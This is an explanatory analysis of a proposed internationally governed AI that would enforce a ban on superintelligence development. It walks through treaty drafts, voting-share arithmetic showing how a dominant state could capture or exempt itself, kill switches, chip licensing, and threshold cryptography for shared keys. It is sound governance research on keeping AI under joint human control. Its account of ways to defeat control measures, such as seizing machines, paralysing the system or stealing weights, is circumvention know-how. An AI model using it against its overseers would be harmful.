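# Jointly governed enforcement AI and the risk of capture by the strongest member state

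## What is jointly governed enforcement AI, and what would count as capture?

An enforcement AI is an AI system that would detect, block or disable AI development that an international agreement forbids. Under joint governance, several states would together write its rules, decide when it acts and share the means of switching it off. Nobody has built one. The idea is part of a wider debate about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Some researchers want governments to ban or postpone superintelligence by treaty because they expect its makers could not control it. The states best able to enforce such a treaty also have the most AI development to restrain.

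The regime consists of the states party to the agreement and the body that runs the enforcement AI. Its dominant member is the state with the most military, economic and AI power. A host state is one with the machines on its territory. One country could easily be both, and joint command would be hardest to maintain in that case.

### The work of an enforcement AI

The closest descriptions of what an enforcement AI would do come from two draft treaties, though both assign the work to human officials and inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would set up an International Superintelligence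 Agency. Both drafts limit the computation used to train an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). They ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Everything else depends on monitoring. The treaty draft would confine any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared facilities. The agency would watch these facilities continuously, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and readings of power, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun declared work at its own site to check the declaration. An enforcement AI would look for mismatches across all these readings.

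An enforcement AI could also grant or refuse permission for training runs. Under the same draft, anyone planning a supervised run must report it beforehand and hand over the training code, and the agency may reject the run if it does not get enough access to the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could automate this step. The flexHEG, a tamper-resistant enclosure with a security processor that fits around an AI chip, could block large computations unless the operator has an unexpired licence, which an enforcement AI could issue or withhold.

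The last task is to disable forbidden runs. The agency in the treaty draft could order a pause, or have hardware powered off if it could not verify what the hardware was doing. If orders fail, the draft allows member states to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. An enforcement AI with such powers would be a weapon, and far more tempting to capture than one that only raises alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to catch violations, does not cover enforcement.

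Speed is the main argument for giving any enforcement tasks to an AI. The treaty draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At half that rate, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a data centre with 100,000 chips would need less than six hours. Under the draft, a challenge inspection requires a majority vote of a council, and the suspected state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A fixed rule inside the chip would be faster than an AI and simpler to audit, so the case for an AI depends on violators disguising their work well enough that enforcement requires judgement.

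### Why states might want joint command

Governments hesitate to restrain their own AI developers because they fear that rivals will carry on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verified rules would ease this fear, because a cautious country could be more confident that its adversaries were not cutting corners. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. On this reasoning, enforcement has to be global.

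A neutral third party would be the ideal operator for an enforcement AI, but Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust. If a single state ran the system, the others would be giving that state the power to shut down their AI industries, and a major power seems unlikely to agree to that. The remaining option is joint command, in which each member accepts the system's authority over itself because it shares control of the system.

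The system's power is a further reason for joint governance. *AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, becomes a de facto world government. It concludes that several governments should run such a project. The argument also applies to a sufficiently capable enforcement AI, perhaps more strongly, because the system's job is to keep competitors from appearing.

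*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. But it warns that proposals for an international agency or monopoly face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they judge the danger smaller than on the present course.

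### The layers of control

A jointly governed system has at least seven points of control, and a different party can hold each one. Two more proposals illustrate this. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, describes AI agents that would carry out a state's instructions except where these breach a designated treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led joint project to build advanced AI.

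| Layer | What its holder decides | An example from the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Who may lawfully give orders, and against whom | A treaty that creates an international agency (If Anyone Builds It) |
| Votes | Which orders the regime gives | An Executive Council that starts with the United States and China (Scher and colleagues) |
| Keys | Which commands the machines accept | A quorum of states that can change the rules in AI chips (Petrie and colleagues) |
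| The model's training | What the AI does with a command, and which commands it refuses | Agents that refuse to breach a treaty (*Treaty-Following AI*) |
| The machines | Who can unplug, open, copy or alter them | Enclosures that wipe their secrets when someone tampers with them (Petrie and colleagues) |
| The territory | Whose police, army and power grid surround the machines | Half of the project's data centres in the United States (Forethought) |
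| The operating staff | Who runs the system from day to day and sees its data first | A Technical Secretariat that proposes verification methods (If Anyone Builds It) |

Suppose the regime's council votes to stop a training run in a member state. The vote counts only if the treaty covers runs of that kind. Key holders must then sign the command, and the AI carries it out if its training disposes it to. The AI runs on machines that sit in some country's building and use that country's electricity, and the engineers on duty can delay the command or report a fault. A legally valid order can still fail at any of these later steps.

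Custody means physical possession of a weapon, material or machine, as distinct from legal authority over it. A host state may have custody of machines that belong to the regime. Even if the rules don't allow the host to do anything with them alone, its soldiers are nearer to them than anyone else's, which would make it easier for the host to seize them.

Positive control is the power to make a system act, and negative control is the power to stop it from acting. A member with a veto has only negative control, as does a government that can cut off the system's electricity. In nuclear weapons, a coded lock called a permissive action link gives negative control to whoever holds the code, because the troops who have custody of the weapon can't use it without that code.

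The line between negative and positive control of an enforcement AI can shift depending on what the chips do by default. If they run until the AI intervenes, a member that paralyses the AI frees every developer from it, including its own. If they run only with a current licence, paralysing the AI eventually stops every licensed chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar default for software updates, in which the processor could block a chip that had missed a regular update, due perhaps every three months. When chips need a current licence, negative control over the licensing system becomes something close to positive control over other countries' AI industries, and a state with chips outside the system would suffer least from using that control.

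### Four forms of capture

Capture means that one member gains the power to use the system alone, to exempt itself from it, or to steer it against the others. It can take at least four forms:

- Open seizure: the host state sends troops into the data centre, expels the foreign staff and announces that it now runs the system.
- Unilateral use: officials of one member secretly obtain enough keys to order the AI to disable a rival's training run, while the joint council goes on meeting as before.
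- Self-exemption by veto: a company in one member state trains a forbidden model, and its government votes down every motion to stop the run.
- Gradual capture through staff and information: over ten years one member comes to supply most of the engineers and most of the intelligence reports, until the others are voting on options that its people drafted from evidence that only its people have checked.

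Designers have thought hardest about open seizure, the easiest form of capture to picture. Forethought, for example, proposes kill switches and split model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The other members can at least see an open seizure and respond to it. Unilateral use may stay hidden until the damage is done, and gradual capture may never involve a single event that anyone could object to.

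A member can also capture the system without breaking any rule. A treaty may grant it a veto from the first day, or it may supply many of an agency's staff with the other members' approval, so the boundary is hard to draw. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States "call the shots day to day". If the members openly agree to that arrangement, a dominant member that does what the treaty allows has not captured the system. It has done so once its daily control gives it the power to settle the decisions that the others were meant to influence, whether or not it has used that power. This could happen, for instance, if no other member understands the AI well enough to question the dominant member's account of what the AI can do.

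### Why a defence against one form can help another

The conflict is clearest in voting rules. If *k* of *n* equal members must agree before the system acts, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it. In a regime of five that requires three votes, it takes three members to block action. Requiring all five votes prevents any smaller group from using the system, but it also lets each member shield its own laboratories. If only two votes are required, it takes four members to block action, so any two allies can turn the system on the other three.

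Kill switches raise a similar problem. Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members access to them, which makes sense for a project that builds AI, because if one state seizes the data centres, another can make them useless. But an enforcement AI monitors its own members, so a government with a forbidden run under way could use the switch to disable the system that would detect it. The designers could make all licensed chips stop whenever the AI goes offline, but then each switch could shut down every member's AI industry.

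Spreading the machines over several countries makes seizure harder, because no host has them all. It also increases the number of places from which someone might steal a working copy, and anyone with a copy would not need to seize the machines. Forethought lists harder information security among the drawbacks of involving more actors. Tight secrecy would help, but restricting who may examine the system makes the other members more dependent on the state that supplies the experts.

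Measures against deadlock can also create a risk of capture. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It lets the agency's Director-General change the training limits immediately when delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This avoids waiting for a slow or obstructive council, but it also lets a member state with leverage over the Director-General influence the limits for up to thirty days without council approval. Full automation would remove the Director-General's discretion and give it to whoever trains the AI, updates it and defines what counts as a violation. Gradual capture would then occur through those tasks.

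A regime probably cannot reduce all four risks at once, and its members will disagree about which to accept. Weaker states have the most to fear from unilateral use. The dominant member is likely to worry more that others will outvote it on decisions about its own laboratories, and it can refuse to join until it gets a veto.

### The position in November 2026

As of 20 November 2026, no state has placed an enforcement AI under joint command. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist, and governments have since taken only modest steps.

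In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections, shared keys or a joint body. Later that month President Trump and six US technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the firms to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no foreign government is party to it.

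The November meetings did not go much further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the meetings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain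 the technology. An alert channel lets one government warn the other about an incident but gives neither any power over the other's chips.

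## Which designs have been proposed, and what would their voting rules allow?

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", a plan for a joint AGI project, has unusually precise voting rules, which makes it a good test of what a strong member of a joint regime could do. Members would have to enforce a ban on large training runs outside the project, and the attached draft treaty sets the majority they would need, although Forethought did not write the plan with an enforcement AI in mind. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but most of the problems described here come from giving one member more than half of the votes, so they would probably remain if the details changed.

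### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

The plan is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The plan has nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are included because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the US would refuse to include China, and leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later.

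Members would agree not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the organisation approved the run and could check that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. Non-member countries that respect this limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the equity, cheap access to some of the project's models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

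Votes follow equity, which the plan divides as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Non-founding members, including companies | 23%, for sale in stages | Only if a country holds it |

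The uncertainty about the 10% affects the vote calculations. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that non-members would receive profits from their equity but no votes.

A simple majority settles most questions. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty counts these as major decisions:

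- which company or companies will develop the AGI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- whether private companies may own and sell the technology
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to exclude a state or company that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
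- enforcement of the organisation's agreements

The two versions of the plan have different rules for major decisions. Forethought's main proposal requires the founders' consent, but its shorter list of major decisions leaves out enforcement. The draft treaty includes enforcement but requires only two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' consent. This difference may well be an oversight in a document that Forethought describes as work in progress, but it greatly affects what the US could do.

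### What 52% of the equity can do

The US would win every vote on ordinary decisions by itself. Forethought intends this, because it makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and speeds up decisions. For an enforcement AI, though, ordinary decisions would probably include the budget, the hiring of engineers, routine software updates and the choice of which intelligence reports to investigate. None of these is on the list of major decisions, and gradual capture would happen through them. The draft does not say who decides whether a question is major. If the board decided this by ordinary vote, the US would control that decision too.

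If every point of equity carried a vote, a two-thirds majority rule would stop the US from acting alone, since it would need another 14.7 points. But the other eight founders have 15 between them, so all nine voting together would have 67%, a third of a point more than required. Everyone else would have 33%, just too little to block them. China could buy all 23 points on sale and still be unable to block an enforcement order against itself.

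But some of the equity carries no votes, and this raises the American share of the votes that remain:

| Who holds the 23 points for sale | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Points that carry votes | US voting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of them | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries hold all of them | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies hold all of them | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies hold all of them | No | 67 | 77.6% |

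If companies hold all 23 points, the US casts 52 of 77 votes and passes the two-thirds test alone. If only issued equity counts, the same is true before anyone buys the 23 points. For the US to reach two-thirds, companies and unsold equity must account for at least 22 of the 23 points if the reserved 10% votes, or at least 12 if it doesn't. The timetable for selling equity is not on the list of major decisions either, so the US could presumably slow the sales to keep its two-thirds.

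The US could then make major decisions under the draft treaty alone. It could order enforcement against any other member, decide which outside countries were in good standing, and amend the treaty, including its voting rules. Requiring the founders' consent would prevent the US from doing any of this alone. It would need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it. Each founding government would count equally, whatever the size of its share.

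But if an American company trained a forbidden model, the other members would have at most 48 of 100 votes for stopping it, or 25 of 77 if companies held the equity for sale. They would lose under either a simple or a two-thirds majority, with or without the founders' consent, because the plan has no rule against the US voting in its own case.

### Why the veto survives every safeguard

The United States would have a veto with any majority of the votes, so the exact number 52 does not matter. Suppose a motion passes when its supporters hold at least a fraction *q* of the votes, where *q* is one half or more. If one member holds a share *s* greater than one half, the others together hold 1 − *s*, which is less than one half and therefore less than *q*. They cannot pass a motion without that member. If *s* is also at least *q*, that member can pass any motion alone.

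Raising the threshold above *s*, or requiring the consent of other members, removes the majority holder's power to act alone but not its veto. These changes can only make it harder for a group to win a vote, and every group without the majority holder was already losing. In "Intelsat for AGI", the founders' consent therefore protects the other members against unilateral use of the system, but not against self-exemption.

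A member with more than 1 − *q* of the votes has a veto, even without a majority, so under a two-thirds rule any member with more than a third of the votes can block.

One solution is to let a minority of votes trigger enforcement. If 30% were enough to order a shutdown, the US could not block one with its 52%, because the other members would have 48%. But the US could also order shutdowns alone, which is worse for the other members than letting it block them. Giving each member one vote, instead of weighting votes by equity, avoids this. Thirty per cent of nine founders rounds up to three, so the US would need two partners to stop another member's training run, and any three other members could stop an American one. It is hard to imagine the US agreeing to let New Zealand, Canada and the Netherlands close an American data centre. The rule would also make false alarms more likely, since a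 small group could halt a competitor's work on weak evidence.

### Votes that can never matter

The opposite problem is a member that has votes but no power. In 1958 the six states of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, shared 17 votes in its Council. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 votes to pass by qualified majority.

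Luxembourg had almost 6% of the votes but could never change the outcome. Its one vote would have mattered only if the supporters among the other five states had exactly 11 votes, one short of the 12 needed. That was impossible because each of those states had an even number of votes. Belgium, with two votes, could change the outcome by raising the total from 10 to 12.

For some decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal, the treaty required 12 votes from at least four states. The four-state condition gave Luxembourg some power, because France, West Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. The founders' consent rule in "Intelsat for AGI" works in the same way, and would make New Zealand's agreement count as much as Japan's.

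On ordinary decisions in "Intelsat for AGI", every member except the US is in Luxembourg's position, because a motion passes if the US supports it and fails if the US does not, however the other 48 points are distributed. If companies took most of the equity for sale and the US passed the two-thirds test alone, the votes of non-founding states could not change major decisions either. These states would be paying for a return on their investment and a place in the discussions. That could still be worth having, since they may get early information and a chance to persuade other members, but it would fall far short of shared control.

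### The other proposals

Most of the alternatives give less detail about voting. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and would verify one another's enforcement. They want the facility in a neutral location and suggest that the US and China could champion the project. They don't propose a voting rule, and they leave the detailed rules for enforcing the ban to others. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the idea and would also have MAGIC prevent anyone else from illegally developing advanced AI.

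This would put the world's most capable AI and the job of suppressing its competitors inside one institution, so the missing voting rule is a serious gap. If the US and China had equal votes and decisions needed a simple majority, each would have a veto and could protect its own companies. If a third group of states held the balance, either power might face an order it had opposed. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few join the most sensitive research. That makes secrets easier to keep, but most members would have to accept technical judgements they could not check.

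Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could develop side by side. National regulators would supervise large training runs. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states that stayed outside this system. A partnership between the US, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs.

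Belfield considers governing the partnership by consensus, by one vote for each state, or by a system like that of the International Monetary Fund, in which larger contributors have more votes. All of these risk deadlock or the US being outvoted, so he thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and consult or notify its allies, which would have no formal decision rights. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the US has first access to the most advanced capabilities.

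The allies would still have some influence under this arrangement, because they could object or leave, taking chipmaking machinery, researchers and cheap energy with them. Belfield thinks the threat of a rival project without the US might persuade it to include them properly, though he doubts that the threat is fully credible, partly because allies in East Asia rely on the US for their defence against China. The same dependence would affect formal votes. Japan and South Korea are both founders in Forethought's plan, and the US needs the consent of only five of the eight other founders, so blocking it would take four refusals. A government that relies on American troops may not feel free to refuse.

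In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. He prefers this to a new treaty organisation, arguing that property law is better tested than any institution governments might invent, and that rich and powerful investors in many countries would have a reason to defend the company against seizure. Foreign states and their citizens could buy shares up to some high limit, perhaps 20% for any one country.

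That limit would not necessarily constrain the host state, because Bostrom mentions it only for foreign investors. It also applies to shares, which may differ from votes. His example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. In a company with a million shares, the holder of 1,000 top-class shares would have a million votes, more than the owners of the other 999,000 shares combined if all of theirs were in the lowest class. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like voting rights to be widely spread. But a buyer would need to know the class of every share to tell whether owning a fifth of the company gave it any influence.

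Even without owning shares, the host government could forbid a product or shut down development under its own laws. Bostrom leaves enforcing AI rules to governments and any agreements they reach, so his model could exist alongside a jointly governed enforcement AI but cannot replace one.

### How Intelsat's voting rules changed

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought chose Intelsat because the US had agreed to share control of an important technology that it could have built alone. In 1964 the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed temporary agreements to own and run a global satellite system. Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic.

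This formula suited the US, the largest user. It also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share further. The US began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could hold at most 17% in total, and the agreements guaranteed that the US share would never fall below 50.5%, which gave it a permanent veto. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system from day to day.

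The US did need a further 12.5% of the votes, from its allies, for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the US needed some European support. The requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever, since the US could then get the votes from Canada, Japan and Australia. None of these rules let the allies pass anything the US opposed.

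According to Forethought, the governing committee made most of its decisions unanimously in practice. The US may have taken its partners' concerns seriously, or members may have seen no point in voting against decisions they could not block. The voting record alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The temporary agreements committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. Talks began in 1969, and the new rules took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much of the system the US used, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, while voting by usage continued in another body. Forethought's plan for AGI copies the two stages. Its first treaty would last until five years after AGI is developed, or until 2045 if that comes sooner.

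It is encouraging that the US, the dominant member, gave up its majority on schedule. But during the first stage it had already made the choice it cared most about, which was to use satellites in high orbits that stay above one point on the Earth. These would serve poorer countries better and help the US compete with the Soviet Union for influence there. A state that dominated the early years of an enforcement AI could likewise choose who trained it and what counted as a violation, and these choices might be very difficult to reverse later.

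The stakes were also much lower at Intelsat. The US and other countries kept separate military satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from the military systems. The US could lose money and prestige if it lost a vote at Intelsat, whereas an adverse vote on an enforcement AI could stop a technology that the US considers essential to its security. Intelsat's voting rules also did not prevent President Reagan from deciding in 1984 to let American companies compete with it.

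### Recusal and capped shares

The most direct remedy for self-exemption is recusal, which bars a state from voting on enforcement against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement measures, so the permanent members can still veto sanctions or military action against themselves.

A cap on voting shares is less drastic. The table shows how much support an order against the US would need from the other members if the US voted no. The last row shows how much it would need if the US were recused.

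| US voting share | Other members' votes needed under a simple majority | Other members' votes needed under a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 40% | More than 83% | Impossible |
| 30% | More than 71% | 95% |
| 20% | More than 62% | 83% |
| US recused | More than 50% | 67% |

Intelsat's cap of 40% would thus leave the American veto intact under a two-thirds rule. Even with a cap of 30%, enforcement against the US would need nearly all the other members' votes, so one or two reluctant allies could block it. For such enforcement to be realistic, the cap would have to be so low that the US also had less say over everyone else's AI. Recusal is better targeted, since the US would keep its full share of the vote in all other cases.

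The US would have good reasons to resist recusal. Without its votes, 48 of the 100 votes in "Intelsat for AGI" remain, and two-thirds of those is 32. If countries held all the equity for sale and the reserved 10% also voted, states outside the founding group, possibly including China, would have 33. They could order an American laboratory to shut down without the support of any American ally. Requiring the founders' consent would prevent this, because at least six of the eight remaining founders would have to agree. But some of those founders have AI companies that would benefit if an American competitor stopped work. The state with the largest AI industry would also face more such votes than any other, because it has more to inspect.

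Recusal has practical weaknesses too. Someone must decide which state a motion concerns. An order against an American company's data centre in Canada might require the US, Canada or both to step aside. A motion to tighten the limit for everybody could be aimed at a single laboratory just below the current limit. A recused government can still put pressure on its allies, or withhold evidence that the other members need to vote. Recusal also does little to prevent unilateral use, because the US would keep its 52 votes whenever the target was someone else.

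Another approach is to require approval before every large training run. The developer's government cannot secure approval with a veto. It must win a vote, and consent requirements can prevent it from winning alone. Forethought's draft partly takes this approach, since members may not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP without approval. But such approval is not on its list of major decisions, so the US could apparently authorise its own training runs by ordinary majority.

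Making approval a major decision that requires the founders' consent would close this gap in the rules, because the US would need five other founders to agree before it could start a run. But if the US went ahead without them, stopping it would still take a vote on enforcement, which the US could block. To avoid that vote, the enforcement AI would have to stop unapproved runs automatically by withholding the chips' licences. The US could then hold back its competitors by voting against their applications, and four other founders acting together could do the same to the US.

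### The case for accepting American predominance

Forethought supports giving the US most of the votes because it thinks that without an international project, the US will probably dominate AI anyway, through its companies or a government project of its own. Other countries would then have no formal influence. A treaty that lets the US win most votes but requires it to find partners for the few most important ones would leave those countries better off. Forethought considers this feasible because the US would give up so little.

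The US would also gain, because its partners could share the costs, contribute researchers and secure its supply of chips. These partners have more to bargain with than Europe had in 1964, when European governments considered building a rival satellite system and concluded that they lacked the technology. Forethought points out that American AI companies depend on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and that no other company can currently replace either supplier. The partners might therefore be able to insist on the founders' consent as a condition of joining.

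This is a good argument for a project that builds AI, where the other members mostly want a share of the benefits and a say over how the technology is used. It is weaker for an enforcement AI. Enforcement is meant to assure each country that the others have stopped, and this assurance matters most for the country that is furthest ahead. If the US can always block action against itself, its partners have to trust that it has stopped. They might still accept a US veto if they believed that American leaders feared losing control of superintelligence as much as they did, since the US would then have its own reasons to stop.

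A regime with an American veto could still detect violations everywhere, publish what it found, and stop forbidden projects outside the US. If the evidence showed that an American company was breaking the rules, Washington would have to protect it openly and face diplomatic consequences. Such a regime would be considerably better than one that excluded the country with the leading AI companies. It would suit close American allies far more than China, which would have no founder's vote in Forethought's plan and could not block an order against itself. A regime that needed both countries would probably have to give both a veto, and the other members could then not force either to comply by vote.

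The timing of any later renegotiation deserves more attention than the initial voting shares. At Intelsat, everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so Europe could wait for better terms. Forethought concedes that the US may be less willing to make this trade if its lead in AI is likely to grow. Under the plan for AGI, the members could still be negotiating the permanent rules up to five years after the project succeeds, when the US might no longer need Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips. The other founders would do better to write the later voting shares into the first treaty, while they still have something to withhold. Even then, they would have only a promise unless the enforcement AI refused commands that lacked the members' consent.

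## Can split cryptographic keys make joint consent a technical requirement?

A treaty can require six governments to agree before anyone uses a system, but a government with access to the system could ignore the treaty. Cryptography can prevent the machines from carrying out a command, or even reading the AI model, until enough members have supplied their keys. The mathematics is decades old and very reliable. The difficulties lie in what happens after the members agree and in what a member can gain by refusing.

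### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir instead proposes a threshold scheme that divides a secret number into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them are enough to recover it but any *k* − 1 give no information about it. The secret can be the key to an encrypted file, so nobody has to split the file itself.

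The scheme works because three points determine a quadratic curve. Suppose any three of five states should be able to recover a secret, the number 6. A dealer picks a quadratic with constant term 6 and two random coefficients, such as *f*(*x*) = 6 + 2*x* + 5*x*², and gives each state a different point on it. All arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13.

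| State | *x* | 6 + 2*x* + 5*x*² | Share (remainder after division by 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 57 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 94 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 141 | 11 |

The secret is *f*(0), a point that no state receives. For any quadratic, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). States A, B and C therefore calculate 3 × 0 − 3 × 4 + 5 = −7, and adding 13 gives 6. Any other three states can do the same with different multipliers.

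States A and B cannot recover the secret by themselves. Their two shares reduce the formula to *f*(0) = *f*(3) − 12, which is the same as *f*(3) + 1 modulo 13. C's share could be any number from 0 to 12, and each would give a different secret. A share of 0 would make the secret 1, a share of 1 would make it 2, and so on. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 13 secrets are exactly as likely as they were before A and B compared shares. The same argument holds for real schemes, which use an enormous prime instead of 13. Two shares contain no information about the secret, so more computing power doesn't help, and even a superintelligent codebreaker would have to obtain a third share.

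### Signing orders without assembling the key

A regime could also use a shared key to sign orders, so that the enforcement AI accepts only those with a valid signature. Shamir describes a company that wants three executives to approve each cheque. They insert cards holding their shares of the key into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. But anyone who had tampered with the device could keep the key and sign alone from then on, so a member state that did this could use the enforcement AI unilaterally.

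Threshold signatures remove this weakness because the full key never exists in one place. Each member uses its own share to make a partial signature, and anyone can combine *k* partial signatures into a complete one. In the example above, suppose the number 2 stands for an order and signing means multiplying the key by the order, so the correct signature is 6 × 2 = 12. A, B and C double their own shares to get 0, 8 and 10. Without revealing their shares, they combine these results as before to get 3 × 0 − 3 × 8 + 10 = −14, which is 12 modulo 13. With numbers this simple, anyone could divide 12 by 2 to find the key. Real schemes prevent this by using elliptic curves, on which multiplication is easy but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

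The dealer could also keep a copy of the key. If the dominant member set up the system, the others would have to trust that it hadn't. Joint key generation removes the dealer. Each state picks its own random quadratic and gives every state, including itself, one point on it. Each state's share is the sum of the five numbers it receives. The key is the sum of the five hidden starting numbers. Nobody ever calculates this sum, and any two states together still know nothing about it. A dishonest state might send out numbers that don't come from a single quadratic, but recipients can check for this with methods that have existed since 1985.

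### The internet's root key

The internet already depends on a key that several people control together. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, uses digital signatures to stop forgers from sending users to the wrong place. The chain of signatures leads back to one root key. IANA, the body that manages this key, uses it to sign the working keys for each three-month period. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists these signings, which usually happen four times a year.

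Verisign, which helps run the system, prepares the list of working keys a month or two before the ceremony. According to CircleID (2023), its staff attend along with outside auditors, representatives of the internet community and staff from ICANN, IANA's parent organisation. Some of the representatives are crypto officers, whose credentials unlock the equipment. Everyone follows a script, and IANA broadcasts the event online. One officer, writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, called a recent ceremony the first in two years with no exceptions to the script.

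This is weaker than a threshold signature, because each secure device contains the whole key and the officers share control only over unlocking it. The devices are also all in one country. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) took place in Culpeper, Virginia, and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) in El Segundo, California. The arrangement works, but nearly everyone involved wants a working internet, whereas governments that held the keys to an enforcement AI would sometimes have strong reasons to obstruct each other.

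An enforcement regime could still copy the three-month limit, so that consent expires unless the key holders meet again, but it would need a faster way to replace a compromised key. Replacing the root key takes two years under the timetable from DNS-OARC, a research centre for operators of the domain name system. The new key appeared in January 2025 and was due to be first used in October 2026, and the old one is due to be revoked in January 2027.

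### Six of nine founders

Forethought applies the idea to model weights in "Intelsat for AGI". If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founding members, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights, making it a 6-of-9 threshold scheme. Doing this with padlocks would take 126 locks and 56 keys per government, while Shamir's method needs one share per government.

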